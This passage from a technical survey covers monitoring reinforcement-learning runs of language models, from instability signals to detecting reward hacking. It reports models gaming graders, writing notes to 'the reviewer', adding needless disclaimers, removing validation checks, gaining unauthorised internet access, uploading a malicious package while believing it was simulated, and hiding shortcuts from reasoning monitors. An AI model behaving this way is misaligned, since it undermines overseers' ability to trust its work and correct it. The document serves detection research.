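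They attribute template collapse to prompts whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. On these prompts, the gradient from the task is weak, but the KL penalty and entropy bonus stay as strong as before. Neither term favors reasoning that is specific to the prompt, so differences in reasoning between prompts fade. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards improved average success for every algorithm and model they tried, though not on every task.

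### Instability after tool calls

A global average can also hide problems in one part of an agent's work. In *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (Microsoft, January 2026), Aditya Challapally argues that this happens with tool use. A search result or an error message puts the policy in situations that its own text would rarely lead to, and the reference model gives low probability to what the policy does there. As tool use grows over a run, more of the updates come from these situations, and a few extreme probability ratios dominate the gradient and raise its variance.

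Challapally recommends splitting tokens into those before and after a tool call and tracking the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio in each group. In his experiment, this percentile grew steadily after tool calls and stayed level or fell in ordinary text, while loss, reward and entropy hardly changed. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth. A batch-wide percentile can miss the change, because if only 2 per cent of tokens follow a tool call, the batch's 95th percentile doesn't reflect how extreme their log-ratios become.

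He also tracks the effective sample size, but warns against reading much into its absolute value.

The evidence is thin. Challapally describes the experiments, which used one unnamed open-weight model, as small, short and designed for clarity instead of statistical power. He says the pattern matches longer production runs but gives no data from them. He also doesn't give a threshold or say how many steps before a failure the warning appears.

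His formula for the variance also divides by the reference model's probability, while PPO and GRPO divide by the probability under the policy that generated the tokens. A low probability under the reference model therefore doesn't enlarge the ratio in PPO or GRPO. It could still enlarge the gradient through a KL penalty, so the argument seems strongest for runs that have one. The split takes little compute, and Hugging Face has built Microsoft's diagnostic toolkit into its trainer.

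### Gradient norm

The *gradient norm* is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Most trainers limit it with gradient clipping, which is separate from the clipping of importance ratios. If the norm $\lVert g\rVert$ exceeds a limit $c$, the trainer multiplies the gradient by $c/\lVert g\rVert$. With a limit of 1, norms of 1.2 and 40 both become 1, so they look the same in a log of the clipped norm. The trainer should log the pre-clipping norm, which PyTorch's clipping function returns, and the share of updates in which that norm exceeds the limit.

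A spike in the gradient norm can come from an unstable policy, a single rare success with a large advantage, or a batch with unusual lengths. The engineer can look for the cause in the rollouts that contributed most to the update. The norm can give some warning of a decline in reward, as it did in LongCat-Next.

An unusually small gradient norm can matter just as much, as it did when Mei and colleagues' run lost its learning signal. But the policy may have stopped learning its task even when the total norm looks normal. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by how much their rewards varied. The task gradient was smaller in groups with less variation, while the gradient from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed the same. Measuring the task gradient separately from the other terms on an occasional batch shows how much of the norm still comes from the reward.

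### Monitors that fired 4,000 steps early

The longest advance warning in this area comes from a test with deliberate faults. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and reduced the numerical precision of its attention layers. In the backward pass, which computes the gradients, they cut numbers to two, one or zero explicit fraction bits.

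Such errors are biased, so they accumulate in a few directions in weight space. To detect them, the researchers subtract the weights of 500 steps earlier from the current ones and compute the singular values of the difference, which show how much of the change lies in each direction. One summary is the *stable rank*,

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_2^2},$$

the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest one squared. It is 1 if the whole change lies in a single direction and higher if the change is spread out.

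At step 15,000 of the run with the worst fault, the stable rank of the recent weight change was 51 per cent of its value in a healthy run. The size of the change was 104 per cent of its healthy value and the stable rank of the weights themselves was 96 per cent, so neither was much of a warning. Loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on a separate test was improving. The loss began to rise near step 19,000. In the run with one fraction bit left, the loss began to rise at step 36,000, and the stable rank of the recent weight change had also changed before then.

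These runs all trained the model to predict text, without reinforcement learning. In text prediction, the loss measures progress, so a rise in loss is a meaningful failure. Policy-gradient updates depend on noisy advantages, and their healthy spectrum may look quite different. The researchers point out that healthy updates can be low-rank. They also compared each faulty run with a healthy twin at the same step, which a team with one large run doesn't have. Step 15,000 is a point at which they compared the runs, not one at which a fixed threshold triggered an alarm. 4,000 steps is also longer than most of the reinforcement-learning runs described so far.

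A second proposed monitor for mixture-of-experts models is the entropy of the router's choice among experts for each token. At a very high learning rate, this entropy fell early and stayed low. A load-balance metric may miss the drop, because each token's routing can become almost deterministic even when tokens are spread evenly across experts. The monitor still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning, but it is worth trying there because changes in which experts are chosen already contribute to mismatch.

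### Clip fraction

The *clip fraction* is the share of tokens whose gradient PPO's clipping removes. Example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes the share of tokens whose ratio differs from 1 by more than $\varepsilon$. That share includes tokens that keep their full gradient, such as one with a negative advantage and a ratio of 1.5, which can be the most harmful token in the batch. It is better to log separate shares for tokens clipped at the upper limit, tokens clipped at the lower limit, and tokens outside the limits that still have a gradient.

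The same code averages over every position in the array, including padding. If responses average 2,000 tokens and the trainer pads them to 8,000, the computed share is a quarter of the true share unless the trainer excludes the padding from the average.

With one update per batch, the clip fraction is always 0. With several updates, it starts at 0 and grows as the policy moves away from the one that generated the data, so its value at the last update is more informative than the mean over all updates.

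A rising clip fraction suggests that updates are getting larger or that the trainer reuses each batch too often. A falling one is ambiguous, partly because a token with a probability above 0.83 can't reach an upper limit of 1.2, so the share of tokens clipped at that limit shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. Normal levels also depend on the algorithm. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, GSPO clipped far more tokens than ordinary clipping but had a steadier mismatch. The clip fraction is useful for tuning the number and size of updates, but it has no track record as a predictor of collapse.

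### Response length

Longer responses can reflect better reasoning or padding that the reward model scores highly. Tokens per correct answer, which is total generated tokens divided by the number of correct answers, helps distinguish the two. It should be measured on fixed held-out problems with a correctness check that doesn't depend on the training reward.

| | Mean length | Correct out of 100 | Tokens per correct answer | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
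|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 50 | 2,000 | |
| Useful growth | 1,600 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Padding | 1,600 | 52 | 3,077 | 30,000 |

The last column separates these invented cases most clearly. Some increase in tokens per correct answer is legitimate, because the problems a policy learns to solve late in a run tend to be harder. Comparing the same problem at two checkpoints controls for difficulty.

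Length bias is hard to remove once the reward model has it. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tests several remedies in PPO, including a stronger KL penalty and a direct penalty on length. With these remedies, responses were often much shorter than with standard PPO, but always longer than before reinforcement learning. The reward was also always lower than with standard PPO, and penalising length often stopped it from rising at all. This suggests that much of the reward gain had come from length.

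Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, argued early on for monitoring length together with perplexity and KL to reference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses better. Length, perplexity and KL changed markedly when the reward and the human judgements diverged. The collapsed policy wrote longer responses with lower perplexity, which is consistent with a model repeating a few wordy patterns. Before PPO training, the reward model already gave higher scores to much longer answers, some with invented facts, in the Chinese test examples where it disagreed most with people.

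The researchers found these metrics by comparing good runs with bad ones afterwards, and they give no thresholds. Early in training, length and perplexity moved similarly under every method they tried, including those that later stayed stable. Some settings looked stable for a while, but the metrics rose slowly, which suggested to the researchers that these runs would also collapse if they continued.

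Responses can also get shorter when something goes wrong, as in Yuan and colleagues' runs with a badly initialised critic. Wang and colleagues call shrinking reasoning a sign of template collapse, but on Sokoban the reasoning shrank both with and without the filter that protected against collapse. An unexplained change in response length is a reason to read some responses, but whether they got longer or shorter isn't enough to identify the fault.

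### Repetition and format errors

A simple measure of repetition is the share of 20-token sequences that have already appeared in the same response. It helps explain odd entropy readings. If a response reasons for 500 tokens at 0.4 nats per token and then repeats one sentence at near-zero entropy until it is 8,000 tokens long, its mean entropy is only about 0.03 nats. The mean is low because the policy failed to end the response, but this could be mistaken for a loss of exploration.

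Format errors are responses in which the grader can't find an answer, for example because the result isn't boxed or a tool call doesn't parse. Counting them separately for complete and truncated responses is useful because a response that hits the length limit usually ends before its final answer.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 per cent at step 3,600 to 0.2 per cent at step 4,000, even though it was trained with Clip-Cov, a method meant to prevent collapse. Over the same period, response lengths reached the limit and the share of responses with a boxed answer fell from 95.2 to 1.0 per cent. Nearly every rollout then failed, so most updates had no reward differences to learn from, and the model never recovered. The signals changed at the same time as accuracy, so they gave no advance warning in this case. They are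 still more timely than benchmark scores, because the trainer can count truncated and unboxed responses at every step, while a team might run its benchmarks only every few hundred steps.

A low error rate is weak evidence that the policy is healthy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, some runs kept almost perfect formatting even though their reasoning had largely stopped depending on the prompt.

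## Finding reward hacking while the reward is still rising

Reward hacking successfully optimises the reward, so a hack can spread while every stability signal looks healthy. The gradient norm stays in its usual range, and entropy falls slowly, as it does when a policy masters a task. Some signals even improve, because a policy that passes more prompts has fewer groups in which every rollout fails.

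*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that the training record can't show whether a rising reward comes from correct responses or from hacks. Two runs could have the same prompts, starting weights, algorithm, random draws and verifier (the program or model that grades the responses), yet every accepted response could be correct in one run while half are hacks in the other. Because the updates depend only on the verifier's verdicts, both runs would produce identical rewards, probabilities and gradients. A monitor that uses only these data must give the same result for both.

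The argument depends on the verifier being the only source of information about correctness. A person who reads the responses adds new information, and so does another grader. Detectors that use gradients or activations usually get new information from labelled examples.

### A score that training never uses

The basic check is a second measure of quality that doesn't influence the updates. Few tasks have a perfect one, but Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built one that does in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. A rule-based program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so software can work out exactly which ones were enough to settle each decision. The true reward combines precision (how many of the cited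 features mattered) with recall (how much of a sufficient reason the explanation covered).

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on a flawed proxy, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so the model could pass by citing nearly everything. The proxy reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward on 96 held-out cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Two runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905, so most of the proxy run's shortfall was missed improvement rather than decline. An alarm triggered only by a fall in true quality would not detect that missed improvement.

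The fall is also easy to miss because it is smaller than the uncertainty in the evaluations during training. Those evaluations used only 8 cases, which raises the uncertainty to about 0.07, from a reported 0.02 or so on 96 cases. The final gap of 0.273 between proxy and true reward is much easier to see.

The number of cited features gave an earlier sign. Within the first third of training, it moved outside the range of all the runs with other rewards, and late explanations cited eight features when only three determined the decision. Word counts weren't unusual, so a length monitor would have missed the padding. But Arunkumar and colleagues knew to count features because they had predicted this hack, and a team facing an unknown hack wouldn't know what to count.

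In all ten replication runs, the flawed proxy led to lower true reward than the exact one, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors. The size of the difference did not replicate.

Real tasks need a substitute for the exact score. For code, the simplest is a set of held-out tests, written from the same specification as the training tests but never used for the reward. These tests catch a policy that has hard-coded the expected answers, but not one that tampers with the software running the tests, because that exploit works on any test.

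For open-ended answers, the substitute is usually a stricter grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model graded answers to medical and science questions against rubrics, and a stronger reference panel regraded checkpoints 25 steps apart. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reward rose sharply, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the HealthBench score kept improving to the last checkpoint.

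The stronger grader reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. The panel still rejected some of the rubric items that grader had newly credited. The share of new credit that a reference rejects is a useful metric because it excludes items on which the policy was already doing well.

New human judgements can catch a hack that nobody wrote a test for, but collecting them is slow and expensive. People can also be swayed by confident or well-formatted text, as graders can. Showing them answers from the starting policy and the current one side by side, unlabelled and in random order, at least keeps them from favouring the current checkpoint because it is newer.

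### Reading the gap

A gap between the training reward and a held-out score can come from reward hacking or from ordinary overfitting, in which the policy memorises the training prompts. Running the training grader on new prompts distinguishes the two. The percentages in this table are invented.

| | Training grader, training prompts | Training grader, new prompts | Independent grader, new prompts |
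|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Real improvement | 75 | 71 | 68 |
| Memorised prompts | 75 | 47 | 45 |
| Reward hacking | 75 | 72 | 41 |

A memorised answer doesn't help on a new prompt, so both graders give it a low score. A general exploit still works on new prompts, so only the independent grader's score stays low.

The comparison is most sensitive when both graders score the same rollouts. On 500 rollouts, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the share of rollouts that pass the training grader but fail the independent one rises from 2 to 6 per cent, the standard error of that rise is only 1.2 points, so the team can detect it without waiting for the average scores to separate.

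Arunkumar and colleagues use a related measure called *selection error*, the probability that a grader prefers the worse of two responses. It is directly relevant to training because group-relative advantages depend on how the grader ranks responses to the same prompt. They measured selection error before training, on explanations built to contain known mistakes, but a team could also compute it during a run from pairs of rollouts that an independent grader has scored.

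The size of the selection error isn't enough to identify the failure. A proxy that checked only recall had an error of 0.132, and the policy hacked it by padding. Random noise in the grading gave a similar error of 0.143 but only slowed learning. A grader that checked only the final decision had the highest error, 0.504, no better than a coin toss. Its reward reached 1.000 almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The team therefore also recorded whether a grader scored explanations too high or too low on average, since policies exploited graders that were too generous about something the policies could easily do.

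### How a second measure loses its independence

A held-out score stops being independent once a team uses it to choose checkpoints, partly because the team will tend to choose checkpoints that scored well by luck. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will overstate the true quality by about 3.7 points on average. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on a fresh set of problems removes this bias.

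The larger problem is that selecting runs by a score favours whatever raises the score, including exploits of its flaws. Suppose a team discards every run whose held-out test results lag behind its training reward. It keeps the runs without hacks and the runs whose hacks also work on the held-out tests. After enough rounds of this, a small gap between training reward and held-out results is no longer good evidence that the policy isn't reward hacking.

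A stricter grader often loses its independence more abruptly. When it finds a problem that the training grader missed, the obvious fix is to add the stricter grader to the reward. The policy then trains against it, so the team needs a different grader for monitoring. If the replacement uses the same language model and a similar prompt, it probably shares many of the stricter grader's blind spots.

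Human judgement becomes a less reliable check when it is used to choose which checkpoint continues, because the surviving policies will increasingly be those that appeal to the reviewers, for good reasons or bad. Bringing in new reviewers helps, as does asking questions that require reviewers to check a fact or run the code.

In practice, a team can keep two held-out sets. It uses one for everyday decisions and opens the other only at a few points fixed in advance, without using the results to choose which checkpoint to keep. Recording every look at the second set helps the team judge later how much it can still trust the results. If a bad result on that set leads the team to change the training recipe, the set has influenced training, and the team needs to replace it before the next decision.

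### How many rollouts to read

Reading a handful of responses feels reassuring, but it rarely finds a hack that is still uncommon. If a share $h$ of rollouts contain the hack, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ random rollouts is

$$1-(1-h)^n.$$

If 0.1 per cent of rollouts contain a hack, someone who reads 50 rollouts has only a 5 per cent chance of finding one. They would need to read about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If they find no hacks in $n$ rollouts, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the hacking rate is about $3/n$. For 50 clean rollouts, that bound is nearly 6 per cent.

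Reading in places where hacks are likely is far more efficient. Suppose 1 per cent of the rollouts contain 80 per cent of the hacks. The hacking rate among them is 8 per cent, and 50 readings find a case 98 per cent of the time. Four groups of rollouts are good candidates:

- The highest rewards in each environment, where a successful exploit should appear.
- Sudden solves, meaning passes on prompts that the policy had failed at every earlier attempt.
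- Unusual lengths for the task, such as a three-line solution to a problem that normally takes a hundred lines.
- Passes on tasks known to be impossible, which can only come from a hack or a broken grader.

Impossible tasks give the clearest evidence of reward hacking, since the reader doesn't need to judge the quality of the answer. Training updates should exclude these tasks, because the model could earn reward on them only by cheating.

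Some of the reading should still be random. The four groups reflect the team's guesses about where hacks occur, and a hack that earns average rewards at normal length would fall outside all of them. The random sample also gives an estimate of the overall hacking rate. Results from the four groups need to be weighted by each group's share of the batch, or that rate will look far too high.

A search that covers too few transcripts can miss serious cases, however carefully people read the results. Anthropic first looked for unauthorised internet access in about 141,000 evaluation transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for simple signs such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.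 This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The incidents were break-ins during evaluations, not reward hacks, but the same method would suit a training run. A simple filter would check every rollout, and a language model would read the 2 per cent or so that it flags.

### Judges with known error rates

A language model can judge far more rollouts than people can, but its flags need correcting. Let $a$ be the share of real hacks that it flags, $b$ the share of honest rollouts that it flags by mistake, and $f$ the share of all rollouts that it flags. The estimated hacking rate is then

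$$h = \frac{f-b}{a-b}.$$

With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.01$ and $f = 0.012$, the estimate is 0.25 per cent. If the true value of $b$ is 0.012, the correct estimate is zero. Measuring $b$ on 1,000 rollouts that people have confirmed as honest gives a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is too large to tell these cases apart. When hacks are rare, having people check the flags works better. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent produces about 20 flags in a step of 2,048 rollouts, few enough for someone to read many of them.

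The other error rate is harder to measure because it requires known hacks. A team can collect these from the audit before the run, or ask a model to write some, but the result applies only to hacks of the same kind. OpenAI already uses language models to search for failures before release, giving them considerable computing time to vary the task and adapt to the tested model's responses. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, these searches have found models that removed validation checks and invented replacement records. The company then builds fixed tests for failures that its existing tests missed.

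A judge's error rates can also change as the policy changes. In the most serious of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested monitors that read this kind of reasoning after the fact. They caught the other three incidents but would have missed this one, because they wrongly concluded from the model's reasoning that no real harm was occurring. Giving a second judge only the actions and their results is a sensible precaution, although Anthropic's test doesn't show how well it would work.

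The trend in misalignment flags can be more informative than their level. OpenAI tracks these flags across reinforcement-learning steps and uses them when deciding whether to continue, modify or pause a run. It warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. Anthropic found training transcripts in which a model interpreted evidence to suit its task, but the rate of this biased reasoning didn't rise over training. The company takes this as a sign that its environments do not directly reward the behaviour.

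Using a monitor's flags to lower the reward can also teach a model to hack in ways that the monitor doesn't detect, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*.

### The Mythos Preview rollback

In February 2026, Anthropic caught two forms of reward hacking during the reinforcement-learning run of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the model also wrote the notes on tasks that mentioned none. It also added excessive disclaimers and caveats, exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty.

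Anthropic rolled the run back three days, to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this behaviour, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again. Rolling back alone would have left in place the rewards that had produced the behaviour.

Both signs were visible in the text of the responses. Notes to a reviewer would be easy to count once someone had noticed them. The count is most useful on prompts that don't mention a reviewer, because an honest response then has little reason to include such a note. Disclaimers are harder to use as a sign because honest answers contain them too. One option is to count them on questions the model answers correctly and with good evidence, since those answers need few caveats.

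Anthropic was slower with an earlier model. It did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training, and it has been building monitoring tools since then. The Mythos Preview case shows that examining responses can reveal a hack early enough that training has to be rolled back by only days. The account gives no hacking rates or step counts, so other teams cannot use it to plan for a specific lead time.

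### Whether training is reinforcing the hack

The hacking rate shows how common a hack is now. To see whether training is making it more common, the engineer has a judge tag the rollouts in a batch that contain the suspicious behaviour, then compares the mean advantage of tagged and untagged rollouts.

In a GRPO group of 16 with one rewarded hack, three honest successes and twelve failures, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

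| Rollouts | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded hack | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Honest successes | 3 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Failures | 12 | 0 | −0.58 |

The hack's advantage is +1.73, while the other 15 rollouts average −0.12, so training is reinforcing the hack while it is still rare. The three honest successes get the same advantage, so training isn't favouring the hack over honest work. With eleven honest successes, the hack's advantage would be only +0.58, so it helps to split the comparison by the prompt's success rate.

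The comparison needs a fair number of tagged rollouts. GRPO scales advantages to a standard deviation of about 1, so the mean advantage over $n$ tagged rollouts has a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. At a hacking rate of 0.1 per cent, a step of 2,048 rollouts contains about two hacks, so it takes about 50 steps to collect the 100 hacks needed for a standard error of 0.1.

False positives weaken the signal further. If 0.1 per cent of rollouts are hacks, and a judge catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest rollouts, only 8 per cent of the flagged rollouts are hacks. If the hacks have an average advantage of +1.73 and the false positives average zero, the mean advantage of the flagged rollouts is only +0.14. Having people confirm the flags before the mean is calculated restores most of the signal.

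Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the exact relationship between an update and the change in a behaviour. Let $s$ measure how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. If the trait depends only on the prompt and the response, its average changes by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

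The trait becomes more common when the update favours the responses that contain it. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. (For traits measured inside the model, a second term accounts for changes in how the model represents the trait.)

The formula also explains why a hack can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. If an update changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, the covariance is proportional to the hack's share of rollouts times its mean advantage. This product is $1/16 \times 1.73 \approx 0.11$ for the group above, but 0.0017 for a hack with the same advantage and a share of 0.1 per cent. The relative growth is the same in both cases, but the second would barely change the overall hacking rate. A real update also changes the probability of responses that the sampler didn't generate, so the advantages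 only approximate $\omega$.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation with a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each training prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, which was correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct, but following the hint often coincided with being correct. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been correct at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The cumulative estimate from the equation closely matched the directly measured change.

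The match is a good test of the measurement, but calculating $\omega$ requires the weights from after the update, so it can't predict the effect of a step before the trainer takes it. The test also used very short answers. In a response of thousands of tokens, $\omega$ is a product of thousands of ratios, and a few extreme values could dominate the covariance. The mean advantage of tagged rollouts is a cruder measure but needs no extra pass through the model.

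*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a formal framework for quantitatively describing the training pressures that cause the change. The aim is to find the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, so that a developer can remove that pressure instead of suppressing the behaviour. The researchers also want measurements that can test the mostly qualitative arguments made about these changes. They report verifying the framework empirically across several training pipelines.

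Measurements from the starting checkpoint can also support a forecast. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines a behaviour's selective advantage as how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations within the group. It uses this advantage and the behaviour's starting rate in an equation for how the behaviour's log-odds change. With one learning constant fitted on a single run, the equation predicted the gains in individual reward components across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. With the same constant and measurements from step 0, it also predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions.

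In the simplest equation of this kind, a constant selective advantage raises a hack's log-odds by the same amount at every step. If that amount is 0.05, the hack takes about 46 steps to grow from 0.1 to 1 per cent of rollouts and another 92 to reach half. An alarm at 1 per cent would then leave about 92 steps to respond before the hack reached half of rollouts, and the last reading before the alarm would still have looked harmless. In practice, the advantage changes as the policy learns and as hacks spread between prompts. The simulator from Deng and colleagues tries to account for these changes.

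### Extra checks for learned reward models

A learned reward model can fail on responses unlike those it was trained on. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curve showed that the model's score can keep rising long after true quality has peaked. Two checks look for responses unlike the training data without anyone having to grade them.

*Ensemble disagreement* uses several reward models trained on the same preferences with different random seeds. Only one needs to supply the reward. Raw scores from different models aren't comparable, so the engineer first rescales each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on rollouts from the starting checkpoint. If the model that supplies the reward later gives a response +3.0 while the others give it +0.2, +0.4 and +0.6, the high score probably reflects an error specific to that model. The engineer tracks the mean gap between that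 model's scores and the others', particularly among the highest-scoring rollouts.

Disagreement among reward models can be a sign of reward hacking, but agreement is much weaker evidence that there is none. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data could give very different rewards once a policy was optimised against them, which is why disagreement is informative. Ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the models differed in their pretraining and not just in their fine-tuning. But some hacks survived because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. For example, if human raters consistently preferred longer answers, all the models would learn that preference and reward padding.

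*Outlier detection* uses the reward model's internal representation of each response. In *InfoRM* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model to compress each response into a small set of numbers, its latent representation, keeping what helps predict human preferences and discarding the rest. They found that overoptimised responses tended to be outliers in this latent space. Their Cluster Separation Index measures how far the policy's responses have moved from its earlier ones. They tested reward models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

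A follow-up from the same group, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures the distance of each response with

$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where $z$ is the response's latent representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of representations from the policy before reinforcement learning. This *Mahalanobis distance* takes the normal spread in each direction into account. A shift of 2 units counts as a distance of 1 where the standard deviation is 2, and as a distance of 10 where it is 0.2. The researchers turn the distances into a probability that a response is an outlier and propose using it to stop training early.

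An unusual response may be a hack, but a policy also moves away from its starting distribution when it learns a better way to answer, so a rising share of outliers is ambiguous in some of the same ways as a rising KL. A hack that resembles common responses may not be an outlier. The outliers are therefore most useful as another group of rollouts to read, starting with those that also have the highest rewards.

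## Signals from the model's gradients and activations

Engineers can look for reward hacking in the policy's *activations* (the vectors that each layer computes for each token) or in the gradient that a particular response produces. An exploit may be visible there before anyone can find it in the text. Engineers still need to confirm any suspected hacking with held-out tests and by reading transcripts.

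### Why the text may lag behind

In *implicit* reward hacking, the model uses a shortcut but writes reasoning that looks honest. For example, a mathematics prompt may contain the answer, 6, disguised as a problem ID. The model's response reasons its way to 6 without mentioning the ID, but when the ID is removed, the same model answers 5. Someone who reads only the first response has little reason to suspect a shortcut.

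Reinforcement learning can also make the reasoning less informative. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested models that other researchers had trained on reward-hacking objectives. Hints in the prompt sometimes led the models to switch software libraries, and a monitor checked the reasoning for signs of this influence. For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the monitor caught 75 per cent of the switches before training, 42 per cent at step 100 and 25 per cent at step 1,200. For the larger GPT-OSS 120B, the detection rate rose from 88 to 94 per cent over 350 steps. The samples were small and the switches were not reward hacks, so the decline in OLMo is only suggestive.

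A detector can flag an exploit early in a response, before the policy has written it, or early in a run, while few rollouts contain exploits. Only detection early in a run gives time to intervene before hacking becomes dominant. To show that a detector can do this, a study has to test it on a series of intermediate checkpoints where hacking is present but not yet dominant, because a good score on a fully hacked checkpoint isn't evidence of early warning. The study also needs labels that come from neither the detector nor the text, and a text monitor tested on the same rollouts for comparison.

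High accuracy doesn't guarantee early warning either. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) tested *probes*, small classifiers trained on activations, as alarms for text that degenerates into loops. On a Mistral model, the probes detected 99 per cent of the failures. But they flagged about the same share of tokens just before a loop as they did much earlier, so they gave no clear warning. On Llama and Apertus models, they flagged 1.4 to 3 times as many tokens just before a loop as they did much earlier. The same comparison would also work for a training run, using steps instead of tokens.

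### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIFT, a method based on the idea that training a model on an honest solution would change its weights in a different direction from training it on a shortcut.

1. Collect prompts and responses from a checkpoint.
2. Compare the activations of each layer with those of the layer before it, and choose the five layers where they change most.
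3. Attach *adapters* to these layers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that can change a model's behaviour while the original weights stay frozen.
4. For each response, compute the gradient of $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ with respect to the adapter weights, where $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is a token of the response. The result is the direction that would make this response more likely. It doesn't depend on the reward.
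5. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
6. Sort the fingerprints into two clusters with k-means, which places each one with the nearer of two centres.
7. Have an expert read the 16 responses closest to each centre. The cluster with more honest responses becomes the honest one. In the experiments, a language model played the expert and didn't know what the loophole was.

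The score of a response is

$$S = \frac{e^{-d_h}}{e^{-d_h} + e^{-d_c}},$$

where $d_h$ and $d_c$ are the squared distances from its fingerprint to the hacking and honest centres. A score above 0.5 means that the hacking centre is closer. It isn't a calibrated probability. If the centres are 0.5 apart, a fingerprint exactly at the hacking centre scores only 0.56.

### The checkpoint experiment

The researchers trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on tasks with a loophole. The mathematics and coding prompts included a hint that leaked the answer, and the logic problems were multiple-choice, so the model could guess. For mathematics and code, they labelled a response as honest if the model also answered correctly when given a wrong hint, and as a hack if it succeeded only with the right one. This is a good test because it doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning. For the logic problems,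 GPT-5 judged whether that reasoning was sound, so those results can't show that gradients reveal something the text does not.

They compared GRIFT with two other detectors. One was a language model with 72 or 32 billion parameters that read each response and judged whether it was a hack. The other was TRACE, from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer from each, and records the expected reward. A model that takes a shortcut earns the reward after very little reasoning, so the area under its curve of reward against reasoning length is large.

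The comparison uses F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found. GRIFT scored about 0.8 on code and logic, TRACE about 0.6 on both, and the text monitor about 0.1 on code and 0.4 on logic. On mathematics, TRACE reached at most 0.53 and the text monitor 0.43 in the early steps.

| Step | F1, GRIFT | F1, clustered activations | Hacks in the "hacking" cluster | Hacks in the "honest" cluster |
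|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 64% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 66% | 18% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 77% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 95.5% | 53% |

GRIFT gave a useful signal at step 5, when hacking was already well under way but not yet dominant. By step 20, hacks made up 92 per cent of responses.

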